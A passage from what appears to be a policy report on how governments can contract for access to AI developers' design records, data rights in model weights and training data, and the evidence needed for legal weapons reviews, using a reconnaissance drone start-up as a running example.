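9. A bidder that does not accept this clause cannot receive the contract. If the supplier later withholds a record for more than ten working days, the ministry may hold back the next payment and reject the version concerned. The ministry will not penalise the supplier merely for disclosing a fault.

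The clause leaves out source code and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) because companies guard these most closely and inspectors can learn a lot without them. One vendor in the Defense Innovation Unit trial hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias, fearing that the answer would reveal its algorithm. The unit replied that source code was neither necessary nor sufficient to answer the question and asked for a description of the vendor's metrics instead. It also promised to keep the answers confidential and to ask permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. This settled the vendor's concerns. OMB similarly advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose model weights. A ministry that wants to retrain the model itself will need data rights that this clause doesn't provide.

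The list in paragraph 2 could also take a more standard form. Lugo and Davis describe an "AI bill of materials", which extends the usual inventory of software components to cover where the datasets came from and how the developer configured the training. Such a document might reveal that the start-up had built on a free image-recognition model whose training data nobody at the company had seen.

The right to question engineers matters because written records can lack detail. Some vendors in the Defense Innovation Unit trial at first gave answers too short for the unit to assess. Compliance went more smoothly when a technical expert, with help from others, was responsible for it. An engineer can also explain what the files leave out, such as why the team tested only in daylight.

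Companies could make this easier by recording their internal debates. Allenhöfer wants lawyers, ethics staff and engineers to review the design together at set points, for example when the requirements are fixed and during pre-deployment testing. They would take unresolved conflicts to more senior staff before work continues. If the start-up held such meetings, the minutes would be worth adding to paragraph 2, since they would show which objections it overruled and why.

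Bidders need to include the time for this work in their prices. The Defense Innovation Unit estimated that each worksheet takes roughly two to six hours at each stage, varying widely with risk, or about 6 to 18 hours for one worksheet at each of its three stages. The unit recommends that the statement of work set out the responsibilities, timetable and cost before the project starts. Site inspections, interviews and ten years of record keeping would add to the cost, but a company that knows about these duties in advance can charge for them.

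The triggers in paragraph 6 cover two kinds of change. The supplier may change the software, and OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring fresh disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components. The ministry may also change how it uses the software, as in the drone case, where it could put the same software on an armed drone. A clause triggered only by new versions would miss this. The supplier might not know about the new use, so the ministry has to start the inspection itself, and its staff would need an internal rule requiring them to do so before they arm the drone.

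Paragraph 7, the flow-down, matters most when the ministry buys from a drone maker that has licensed the start-up's software. OMB acknowledges that what an agency can learn through a reseller or integrator depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate, so the flow-down belongs in the solicitation.

The last sentence of the clause tries to reconcile two pieces of American advice. OMB tells agencies to identify its documentation requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the Defense Innovation Unit wants vendors to be able to reveal weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual consequences. A clause can partly do both by penalising concealment but not disclosure. A supplier may still keep quiet about serious faults for fear of losing the follow-on order, which is another reason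 to require records from the start of the work, before anyone knows which results will be embarrassing.

### What existing precedents demand

Several governments already ask for parts of this. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of a contract deliverable drafted by Australian defence researchers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* explains how the ministry's own teams should apply its ethical principles for AI. The European Union refuses to fund certain autonomous weapons through its European Defence Fund. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance that applies the OMB memorandum to military purchases (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The table compares what developers are expected to do under each of these and under the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets.

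| Precedent | Documents | Tests | Staff and process | Effect on a bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's draft assurance plan | Plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements | Contractor sets test milestones | Working group, if the contract calls for one | None unless a contract adopts it |
| Defense Innovation Unit worksheets | Written answers at three stages | Description of the vendor's metrics | Repeated discussion with the unit's experts | Binding only through the agreement |
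| JSP 936 | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Directs the ministry's own teams |
| European Defence Fund exclusion | No demand | No demand | No demand | No funding for the excluded weapons |
| OMB memorandum and October 2026 guidance | Use policy, model summaries, user guides | Vendor's own results, if the agency asks | A contact for feedback on outputs | Can decide eligibility and payment |

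The European exclusion is the most strictly pass-or-fail of the five rules, but it concerns a project's purpose. The 2021 regulation that set up the fund bars support for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people, with an exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The start-up's reconnaissance software would pass easily, and the exclusion would give nobody a right to see its training data. A rule about purpose is also only as reliable as the project's description, which in the drone case mentions no weapon.

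UK Ministry of Defence staff have firmer instructions in *JSP 936*, but it describes itself as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is a realistic way to manage an organisation, but a reluctant bidder could use it to argue for more time. Britain has made more concrete progress on testing. It has an AI Model Arena, which Goussac and Boulanin describe as a standard platform for evaluating models against defence benchmarks. Buyers can use such a platform to compare rival products without seeing how their developers made them, so it complements an access clause but does not replace one.

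The American documentation rules have the most force. Under the OMB memorandum, an agency buying a large language model must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, guides for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The cards often summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. An agency that needs more may ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, the methods and results of bias tests, training done outside the United States, and any changes a reseller made to the model. It may also use the answers to score bids, if it stated this in the solicitation.

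The memorandum's purpose limits its value for weapons. It implements an executive order meant to keep ideological bias out of government AI, so its questions concern whether answers are truthful and politically neutral. The drone software does not generate text, so it falls outside the basic rule, although agencies must consider whether to extend the requirements to other AI models they buy. National security systems, which legally include equipment integral to a weapon, are exempt. The memorandum only encourages agencies to apply its terms to these systems and refers them to other policies such as Directive 3000.09. If the ministry were the Pentagon, arming the drone would therefore weaken the case for applying these documentation rules. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

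According to Harper, the Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026 gives officials three templates for applying the memorandum. The office that needs the AI uses the first to select transparency requirements. The second lists the documents for bidders to supply, and the third provides contract language. The guidance suggests making the documents a formal part of the proposal, which would bring them close to a condition of award. John Tenaglia, who issued the guidance, said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let each part of the Pentagon tailor the wording to its own purchases.

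The contract template is meant to go in the statement of work. In a commercial purchase, the vendor's licence could override the template's terms if the contracting officer treats that statement as part of the specification. Putting the terms in the contract schedule would be safer.

Australia's draft comes closer to showing how a developer works. It grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 participants from 45 organisations. The contractor would write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) that explains, among other things, what decisions the AI will make or support, how operators will work with it and how the software prevents misuse. The plan would also name the legal and ethical experts who guided the work and list the design milestones at which the contractor will run tests. Devitt and colleagues would also require the contractor to explain how it will supervise subcontractors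 and include their records in the project's. A table would show where the plan addresses each requirement, so an evaluator could spot gaps quickly.

A plan only states what the contractor intends to do. The draft gives the Australian government no express right to check the plan against the training data, so a buyer would need to pair it with something like paragraphs 1 and 2 of the sample clause. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian defence research body that published the report, recommends a LEAPP only where an ethical risk assessment comes out above a certain threshold, and expects the plan to inform weapons reviews. A camera drone for reconnaissance might well fall below that threshold. The ministry would then have no plan to consult when it later armed the drone, unless the first assessment had considered potential weapons use. The draft is also only an example,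 and the Australian defence department has not approved it for official use.

The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets, first published in November 2021, involve the most contact with the developer. Vendors, Pentagon partners and the unit's own managers answer questions during planning, development and deployment, then meet to discuss the answers. The aim is to disclose and document problems, even if nobody has solved them yet. This lets the buyer see the design while it can still change, instead of only receiving documents at delivery.

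The 2022 trial also produced the best available evidence for making access compulsory. Most of the vendors that reached the deployment stage were reluctant or slow to explain how they ran and monitored their models unless the government had specifically required it. The Defense Innovation Unit therefore recommends addressing responsible AI in the request for proposals and the statement of work. The group of vendors was small. They had also agreed to work with an agency unusually interested in responsible AI, so others might be even less forthcoming.

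It also found that the Pentagon often lacked the staff or tools to monitor vendors after deployment, and that its customers rarely set aside money to do so. As far as the unit knew, nobody in the US defence establishment had yet audited an AI system in use. An access clause would have achieved little under those conditions, because the Pentagon would have had nobody to use it.

None of these precedents gives the buyer a clear right to run its own tests. To fill that gap, the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI pathway called for standard AI contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring, as Goussac and Boulanin note.

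That language does not seem to have appeared. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no timetable for producing it. By May 2025 the Pentagon had told GAO about a new strategy, a draft decision aid and several planned products, including information on its access to training data. The steps GAO listed did not include standard contract language on testing, and GAO considered its recommendation only partly addressed.

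The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* contains questions for buyers about whether their requirements cover documentation, access to data and "access for model auditing". *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, a department presentation about the toolkit, lists the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets among its sources and links the toolkit to the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires before development and fielding. The questions are good, but an official who answers "no" still has to negotiate the missing term.

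The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, as McCarter & English summarise it, defines responsible AI as models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, and it told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line. The definition neither mentions nor forbids independent testing or access to design records, so a contracting officer may still ask for both.

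Officials who ask for access to the design process will get little help from earlier contracts. GAO found in April 2026 that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked, and that their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this. Until they do, an officer who negotiates a good access clause has no regular way to pass it on to other officers.

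## Rights in training data, model weights and software

The sample access clause would let inspectors read the start-up's records. To retrain the model or give it to another company, the ministry would also need data rights, a licence to use, change or share technical data and software. Buyers often call both things "access", and so may pay for one while expecting the other. In the drone case the word could cover five different rights:

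- to see how the start-up made the software, for example by reading the list of image sources;
- to test it, for example on the ministry's own video;
- to use it, on one drone or a thousand;
- to modify it, for example by retraining the model on new types of vehicle;
- to pass it on to another agency, an ally or a rival company.

A ministry with a copy of the software can run and test it without knowing which images the start-up used to train it. An inspector may learn this from the start-up's files but still have no right to change anything.

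### The Pentagon's standard licences

American data rights rules, part of the defence supplement to the FAR (DFARS), mostly concern how the government may use, modify and pass on data and software. The government's licence depends mainly on who paid for development. The current text is in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which, like the new Part 12, is a temporary deviation.

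| Licence | Who paid | What the government may do itself | Whom it may pass the material to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government alone | Anything | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | Both | Anything, within government | Other firms, for government work only |
| Limited rights (technical data) | Developer alone | Use and change it, but not to manufacture | Nobody without permission, with narrow exceptions |
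| Restricted rights (software) | Developer alone | Run it on one computer at a time, and modify it | Other agencies, and contractors for listed tasks |
| Commercial licence | Usually the developer | Whatever the vendor's licence allows | Whatever the vendor's licence allows |

Government purpose rights can seriously hurt a developer's business, because "government purposes" include competitive procurement. The Pentagon may give the software to a rival, under a duty of confidentiality, so that the rival can compete for the next contract. These rights nominally last five years from signing, though the parties can negotiate a different period. After that, the government has unlimited rights, which allow it to let others sell the software.

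Restricted rights are much tighter. A ministry with 200 drones would need a copy of the program for each drone or a wider licence. Its own staff could modify it, and contractors could change it to fix faults, make it work with other programs or respond to an urgent tactical situation.

The standard licences do not restrict the purposes for which the government uses the material internally, except that they ban using limited-rights data for manufacturing. A standard licence for reconnaissance software would therefore not by itself stop the government from putting that software on an armed drone, but a commercial licence might, because the vendor writes its terms.

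The government normally gets only limited or restricted rights for 20 years in work it funds through SBIR and STTR, two federal research programmes for small businesses. Officials are not allowed to make an award conditional on the firm agreeing to a special licence. A start-up that built its first model with this funding could therefore keep most of its control over the model.

The DFARS definitions of software and technical data mention neither model weights nor training data. Software means programs, source code, algorithms and related material, while technical data means recorded information of a scientific or technical nature. Weights resemble data because they are a list of numbers, but they also resemble software because the program cannot recognise anything without them. A contract can avoid a dispute by naming the weights and stating which licence covers them. A buyer also cannot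 safely rely on the rule that gives the government unlimited rights in technical data needed for "training purposes", because "training" in that rule has traditionally meant teaching people to operate equipment.

### A base model, retraining and an interface

Suppose the start-up spent $6 million of its investors' money on a base model that recognises objects in photographs. The Pentagon then pays it $2 million to collect aerial images and retrain the model to recognise military vehicles. The two share the cost of an interface that shows the results to analysts. The start-up has not offered any of this to the public, so no commercial licence applies.

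| Part | Start-up paid | Pentagon paid | Licence | May the Pentagon give it to a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $6 million | Nothing | Restricted rights | Only for listed tasks |
| Retraining | Nothing | $2 million | Unlimited rights | Yes |
| Interface | $400,000 | $600,000 | Government purpose rights | Yes, for government work |

If the Pentagon treated the product as one $9 million program, the product would have mixed funding, and the Pentagon would get government purpose rights in all of it, including the base model. To avoid this, DFARS tells agencies to trace the money at the "lowest practicable segregable portion" of the software, such as a single subroutine. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) calls the resulting patchwork "Swiss cheese data rights".

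The size of each contribution does not affect the licence. The Pentagon would get the same licence to the interface whether it had paid $990,000 of the $1 million or $10,000. This gives the start-up a reason to put some of its own money into the retraining, since $100,000 would be enough to reduce the Pentagon's unlimited rights to government purpose rights. Overspending on a fixed-price contract would not have this effect, because development costs above the price do not count as private funding.

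The division between privately and publicly funded work no longer works once the start-up retrains the base model, because retraining usually changes the model's existing weights. Each weight may then reflect both the private $6 million and the public $2 million, and nobody can extract the government's part. An article in the National Law Review warns contractors that the government may claim fine-tuned weights as "developed under contract", even if the base model was entirely commercial. It finds no clear answer in the regulations. The retrained weights seem to fit best under mixed funding. If so, the Pentagon could give a rival the whole model for government work, even though the base model cost three times as much as the retraining.

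Engineers can avoid some of this by freezing the base model and training a small set of extra weights on top of it. The extra weights are stored in a separate file and funded separately, and the Pentagon would have unlimited rights in them. But they don't work without the base model, so a rival that received only that file couldn't use them.

If the start-up had already sold its base model to customers such as traffic authorities, its ordinary commercial licence would govern the software. DFARS also contains Part 12's limit on demands for technical information, except that the Pentagon can require information documenting modifications it paid for. Records of the $2 million retraining would seem to qualify.

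The parties can settle many of these questions before award. Bidders must list the data and software they intend to deliver with restrictions, and a bidder that omits the list and does not then supply it becomes ineligible. The Pentagon may weigh the effect of those restrictions when it compares bids, but it may not make an award depend on a bidder surrendering rights in privately funded software beyond the standard licence and a few listed exceptions. That rule limits the pass-or-fail method, but it does not seem to forbid a compulsory access clause in a negotiated contract, provided the clause only lets inspectors see records and keep some copies under a standard licence.

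### Dependence on one supplier

The Pentagon's concern about licences comes from long experience with aircraft and vehicles. In July 2006, GAO reported that the Army and Air Force lacked technical data rights they needed to sustain several weapon systems, including the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter. The lawyer Roland Trope quotes the findings in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). The Air Force wanted its own depots to be able to maintain the C-17 in a national emergency, but it lacked the data rights, and some of the manufacturer's suppliers declined to provide the data. GAO attributed the problem mainly to decisions officials had made years earlier, when they bought the systems.

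Pentagon policy has since moved back towards acquiring rights. According to the Department of Defense (DoD) guidebook, officials first tried to get rights to all technical data, then assumed they needed few or none, and the department now prefers tailored licences. But the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Air Force had no reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended in the programmes under review. Officials in one programme office had not been required to attend training on the subject.

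An AI supplier can have an even stronger hold on its customer, because a model may need retraining when nothing has broken. If an enemy repaints its vehicles or covers them with nets, the drone software may start to miss them, and whoever can retrain the model then decides how soon it recognises them again.

Under DFARS, officials should generally negotiate for extra rights only when they need to disclose the material outside government, or when competition will probably save more than the rights cost. Suppose the start-up charges $500,000 for each retraining, a rival would charge $200,000, and the start-up wants $3 million for the rights the rival would need. Each retraining by the rival would save $300,000, so the purchase would break even after ten. At two a year, that would take five years, by which time the Pentagon may have replaced the model. This calculation leaves out the risk that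 the start-up goes bankrupt or has no engineers free in a war, and that risk may be the better reason to buy the rights.

Pentagon officials are not well placed to make such estimates. Before the guidebook appeared, they told GAO that the department lacked expertise in valuing intellectual property and in financial analysis. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Cadre* page describes a group of specialists who can now help programmes with special licences. A cheaper precaution is a priced option, which an older Pentagon brochure, *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, suggests when needs are uncertain. The start-up would quote its $3 million while it still had competitors, and the Pentagon would decide later whether to pay.

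### The 2025 supplement and its silence on who retrains

On 25 August 2025 the Pentagon published a 15-page supplement to the guidebook on intellectual property strategies for AI programmes. Trope quotes its list of possible objectives, which include keeping a system running without depending on its contractor, moving AI to other platforms or to allies, expanding from a first mission to broader ones, and complying with responsible AI requirements. None of the objectives is to find out how a developer designed a model, though meeting the responsible AI requirements might involve doing so.

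Under the supplement, officials should consider separately the data used for training, evaluation, input and output. It lists "model data" as a separate type, covering the weights and other parameters of a trained model, and explains that these determine whether anyone can maintain and retrain the model or modify its behaviour. If a programme will retrain models or move them between platforms, its strategy should address how the Pentagon will secure rights to training data, weights and supporting documentation. The supplement is more specific than the DFARS definitions, but it is planning guidance, so the Pentagon gains no rights from it until a contracting officer negotiates the terms.

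Trope counted nine references to retraining and considers it the document's main theme. Trope mainly criticises the phrase "if the program will retrain models" because it leaves unclear whether the developer, the Pentagon's own engineers or a competitor under contract would do the work. Each possibility calls for a different licence, and a developer willing to retrain its own model might refuse to let a competitor do it. If the two sides don't settle this before the contract is awarded, they may not discover their disagreement until the Pentagon wants the model to do something new, such as help with targeting.

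The criticism is largely fair. Guidance for many different programmes cannot say who will do the retraining in each, but it could have told officials to settle that before signing. The list of objectives does mention modification "by the Government or non-Government partners", so the drafters evidently had outsiders in mind. They also wanted each strategy to explain why the government needs particular rights and to describe the intended uses. An official who followed that advice would probably have to raise the question of control with the developer.

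Trope draws conclusions from other passages that the text does not support. Trope infers from the reference to modifying a model's behaviour that the Pentagon does not mainly want to repair models whose performance has declined, yet the same entry puts the ability to "maintain and retrain models" first. Trope also suspects that the Pentagon will choose contractors by their willingness to let it act without restrictions. It may favour such bidders, but the DFARS text bars it from requiring them to give up rights in privately funded software as a condition of award.

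### Why developers keep their models closed

The guidebook describes intellectual property as a form of business capital. In the example, the start-up hopes to recover its $6 million by selling the base model to many customers. A rival that obtained the weights could offer much the same product without that expense. *Scientific American*, which Trope quotes, explained in 2023 that developers often hide the model because the algorithm is already public, and that some hide the training data instead.

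Training data can be as valuable as the model. According to Law360's *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights*, rights in a dataset can let the government build a comparable AI system without seeing the original source code. A start-up that protects its weights might therefore still lose its advantage if it hands over its labelled images under a broad licence.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), a white paper hosted by George Mason University, describes handing over source code, proprietary datasets or software architecture as far outside the norm for commercial AI firms. The Aerospace Industries Association's *DIB Adoption of AI for Defense Applications* calls for industry to keep ownership of AI models, with licences that reflect what each side contributed. The association has an obvious interest in that outcome, but its position is close to existing law. The guidebook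 explains that the developer normally remains the owner even when the government has unlimited rights.

Developers also have a technical reason to want control over retraining. New data can change a model in ways they did not expect, and their earlier test results may no longer apply. If the Pentagon retrained the drone software on desert images and the software then performed worse in towns, the start-up could reasonably deny responsibility. The Pentagon would have to repeat the tests and keep its own record of the changes, since it would be one of the model's developers.

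These arguments are strongest against letting a buyer copy, modify or pass on the weights and the full set of images. They are much weaker against showing government inspectors a list of image sources or the results of failed tests, because a rival could not build a working product from these. Disclosure still carries some risk of theft, and some firms will not bid if a buyer asks for too much.

### AI as a remote service

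DFARS licences apply to what a contractor delivers or otherwise provides. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore tells officials to match every deliverable with a licence, because software has no value to the government without both a copy and a licence. A remote service can leave the government with a licence but no copy. For example, if the start-up ran the model on its own servers, the Pentagon might have unlimited rights in the weights it paid $2 million to retrain but no copy of them.

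The supplement says only that buying AI as a service "may add complexity". Trope explains that to do anything to the model directly, the government would need a contractual right to reach it, either through a remote connection or by entering the premises where it runs. Those premises may belong to another company, whose consent the developer would need. The contract should also settle who controls the data the model receives and whether the model will learn from it.

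Testing becomes harder too. The Pentagon could send test images through the ordinary service, but the start-up might replace the model the following week. After a serious error, investigators would want to test the version that made it, and only the start-up could have kept that version. A service contract therefore needs a few terms that a software purchase could do without:

- the start-up keeps a copy of every version that the Pentagon has used;
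- it gives notice before changing versions;
- it provides a separate account for testing;
- it keeps a record of what went into the model and what came out.

The parties could also deposit copies with a neutral custodian in case the start-up closes. A service helps oversight because the developer can record every use in one place. If a drone carries its own copy, the record may be lost with the aircraft.

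### What an OT leaves open

The DFARS clauses do not automatically apply to OTs, so the parties can write their own definitions and licences. They could state that "model" includes the weights, keep the base model closed and let the Pentagon retrain only the extra weights added to it. In an OT, a developer can also offer less than limited or restricted rights in noncommercial material, which are the least the Pentagon may accept under DFARS. The Pentagon can demand that a bidder surrender privately funded rights, which DFARS does not allow it to require.

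The Pentagon reissued its manual on contractor data on 21 November 2025, and Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* reports that it covers other transactions (OTs) as well as ordinary contracts. For programmes on the software pathway, the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* requires the programme manager to check the licence of any commercial or proprietary software that the intellectual property strategy did not already identify. The check should come before engineers build that software into the government's own, when officials could still choose another product if the licence forbids retraining.

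An OT should also record who paid for each part, because this will matter again if production moves to a DFARS contract. DFARS treats development as privately funded if its costs were "not allocated to a Government contract". A developer could argue that an OT is not a contract in this sense, so work under it was privately funded. A sentence in the OT could prevent this argument, which may fail anyway.

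### Whether a licence reveals the design

Unlimited rights in a finished model, the best licence available under the rules, help the Pentagon test the model but do not show how it was developed. If the start-up delivers its model with these rights, the Pentagon may copy it, publish it, use it in weapons or give it to one of the start-up's rivals. Pentagon engineers can run a million images through the model and may discover that it mistakes buses for armoured vehicles. They can guess at the cause, but they cannot determine from the weights whether the training set contained too few buses, whether somebody labelled them wrongly, or whether the start-up knew about the fault when it delivered the software.

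The licence does not oblige the start-up to hand over its records either. The Department of Defense brochure notes that the DFARS clauses do not require delivery of data or software, so each contract has to list what the government wants delivered. It also warns that "mere access" may not protect the government. An inspector who has only read a file on the start-up's premises will have no copy of it if the company later closes.

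Three rules within the Department of Defense text can nonetheless help a buyer get design evidence:

- If the contract specifies a test as part of the work, the government gets unlimited rights in the results, whoever funded the software. The Pentagon may make those rights a condition of award.
- If the contract includes a deferred ordering clause, the Pentagon can order data generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the last item or the contract ends, whichever is later.
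- If technical data does not meet the contract's requirements, the Pentagon can withhold up to 10 per cent of the price.

In the example, the Pentagon could specify a test at dusk and low altitude, and list the full results as a deliverable. If it decided two years after delivery to arm the drone, it could order further records from the retraining. It could not use deferred ordering to get the base model's history, because the start-up created that before the contract.

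The Pentagon may have to offer something in return for the base model's history. DFARS lets it accept lesser rights "in return for other consideration", and it has more rights than it needs. It could take government purpose rights in the $2 million retraining instead of unlimited rights, with a period longer than the usual five years. The start-up could then keep competitors from selling the retrained version commercially. In exchange, it would give the Pentagon records of the base model's image sources, known faults and failed tests, which no standard licence would provide.

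## The evidence that testers and weapons reviewers need

Government testers need records of image sources, known faults and failed tests to decide which conditions to try, and the government lawyers who review new weapons need them to judge whether a force could use a system lawfully. In the drone case, neither group has much to do while the drone carries only a camera. If the ministry decides to arm it, both will need answers quickly, many of which will be in the start-up's files.

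### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that have joined it to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Australia, Britain, Ukraine and all the members of the European Union are parties. The treaty binds states, so a developer has to help with a review only if national law or its contract requires it.

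A ministry that buys a finished weapon abroad also has a duty to conduct its own review, because the exporting state may have joined different treaties or may plan to use the weapon differently. The importer is also likely to know the least about how engineers built the weapon.

Timing affects what a review can achieve. A lawyer who sees the armed drone's design early can still ask for a confidence score or more training images of buses. A month before adoption, the ministry has already spent the money, and the lawyer can only approve, restrict or reject the drone.

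Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether the force can direct it at a specific military target. AI rarely changes the first two answers, since an explosive charge injures people in the same way whatever chose the target. The third question is much harder because the answer depends on how often the software confuses a bus with an armoured vehicle, and in which conditions. Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", so the reviewer can also give a partial answer, for example by clearing a drone for open desert but not for towns. That requires test results for each setting, not just an overall average.

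The treaty does not set a test method or an acceptable error rate, so two careful states could reach different conclusions about the same drone. It also does not require them to publish their results.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own directives on acquisition and the law of war. Its lawyers ask similar questions, based on the treaties the country has joined and on customary law. The main difference is that the Pentagon can rewrite these directives itself, which a treaty party cannot do with Article 36. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026, would make legal review a statutory duty for autonomous weapons and for AI used in lethal targeting. Lawyers would complete a preliminary review before prototyping or formal development, and an updated one before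 fielding.

### Directive 3000.09 step by step

For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon adds a second process under Directive 3000.09. In the version of January 2023, a system goes through five steps.

1. Officials classify it as autonomous, semi-autonomous or exempt.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stop or consult its operator. The test plans and a preliminary legal review must be ready by then.
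3. Engineers verify that the system meets its specification and validate that it does the job its users need. Testers then try it in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts.
4. Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By now the tests should have demonstrated what the design promised, operators should have training and procedures, and the legal review must be final.
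5. After fielding, the Pentagon monitors the system and tests it again when it changes.

The senior approvals do not apply to semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, to some supervised defences against incoming attacks, or to systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. These weapons still need testing and a legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

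The first exemption could easily cover the armed drone. If the software suggests vehicles and an operator chooses which one to hit, the weapon is semi-autonomous and no under secretary has to approve it. But the operator still relies on the software's labels, so the ordinary testers and lawyers need the same evidence about how it labels buses that the senior officials would have wanted.

The White House's deadline for updating the directive fell in early September 2026. The steps above come from the 2023 version, which the Senate committee's bill still referred to in June, so anyone drafting a contract should check which version is in force. The bill refers to each directive "or successor directive", and a contract can do the same. It can also list in full the evidence it requires, so that those requirements would remain if the directive were shortened.

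### From a reviewer's question to a contract deliverable

Neither Article 36 nor the directive gives a government any right against a developer, so the contract has to name the specific records a reviewer needs to answer each question. For the drone software, the questions, records and contract terms might be linked as follows.

| Reviewer's question | Design evidence that answers it | Contract deliverable |
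|---|---|---|
| Has the software learned from places like those where the drone will fly? | Training images counted by vehicle type, terrain, light and altitude | A data sheet for every dataset, updated at each retraining |
| How often does it mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one? | Results for each condition, with the number of trials | Full test logs, including failed and abandoned tests |
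| Were those tests fair? | The list of images used for training and for testing | Identifiers for both sets, so that testers can look for overlap |
| What did the developer already know was wrong? | Fault log and minutes of design reviews | A fault list at delivery and at every update |
| What happens when the picture is poor or an enemy jams the link? | Confidence thresholds and results of jamming trials | A failure analysis and a copy of the software for government tests |
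| Can an operator notice a mistake and stop the attack in time? | Trials with real users, including reaction times | Trial data and a working copy of the display |
| Could an investigator reconstruct a strike? | Design of the event log | The log format and the software to read it |
| Is this the version that the lawyers reviewed? | Version history of the model and its base model | Notice of each change and a stored copy of each version |

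Documents are not enough for two of the rows. Government testers cannot use them to measure the effect of jamming or an operator's reaction time, so the contract has to require the supplier to give testers software they can run.

The detail in the second row matters because error rates can vary with conditions. Suppose the start-up reports that its software mistook civilian vehicles for military ones in 2.9 per cent of 1,000 test images. In the log, 900 of the images showed vehicles in daylight, with 9 mistakes, and 100 showed them at dusk, with 20. The error rate was therefore 1 per cent by day and 20 per cent at dusk. An analyst watching video at noon can accept the daylight rate, but a commander planning attacks at dusk needs the dusk rate, which can't be worked out from the average alone.

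The number of trials matters too. If the software made no mistakes on 60 images of buses at dusk, its true error rate could still be about 5 per cent. When a test finds no errors, the highest error rate consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of trials. This calculation assumes that the images are independent. Sixty frames from one video of one bus are closer to a single trial, and a reviewer can tell this only from the record of where the frames came from.

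Section 1652 of the Bill Sponsor text would make some of this evidence a condition of award. It would forbid the Pentagon to sign, renew or extend a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first supplied an AI bill of materials. The contractor would have to list each model with its version, origin and lineage, and each training dataset with its supplier, country of origin and processing history. It would also have to be able to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

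This goes further than any existing American documentation rule, and it would answer the last question in the table well. But it is meant mainly for security, to help officials quickly find which systems contain a compromised component. It calls for performance metrics such as accuracy, but not for failed tests, test conditions or a list of known faults. A start-up could therefore comply in full while reporting only its 2.9 per cent. The section would also apply through DFARS, so it might not cover many prototypes bought through OTs.

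### Whether records can predict a neural network

A sceptical engineer might object that none of these records shows what a neural network will do. The drone software distinguishes a bus from an armoured vehicle using millions of weights set during training, not rules that someone wrote. Two models trained on the same images can score alike in tests and still behave differently on unfamiliar images. Even if a model's file is complete and accurate, the model could fail in a way nobody has recorded. The engineer might conclude that the ministry should spend its money on testing the finished software instead of on the files.

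The premise is right, and no reviewer should approve a weapon on its paperwork. But testers cannot try everything. Suppose the drone might meet ten types of vehicle in five kinds of light, at six altitudes, over four kinds of terrain and in five kinds of weather. That makes 6,000 combinations. At 60 images each, which would only rule out error rates above about 5 per cent, the ministry would need 360,000 images. It has to choose where to look, and the design records help it choose:

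- If the training set contains 40,000 vehicles in daylight and 300 at dusk, the testers should start at dusk.
- If the fault log mentions tractors with trailers, they can check whether the start-up fixed the fault and then try similar shapes, such as lorries towing boats.
- If every past test used video from 3,000 metres, they should add low approaches.

The ministry also needs the records to check its own tests. If its testers happened to take their images from the same public collection that the start-up used for training, the software would do better in the tests than in the field, and the testers could discover the overlap only from the list of training data.

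However, design evidence is better for justifying a restriction than an approval. A lack of dusk images is a good reason to forbid attacks at dusk until someone has tested them. But such attacks could still be unsafe even if there were many dusk images, because the images might all come from one road. The evidence is also weaker if the start-up built on a free base model whose training data it never saw. It should then enter "unknown" in the data sheet, so that the testers at least know to assume less.

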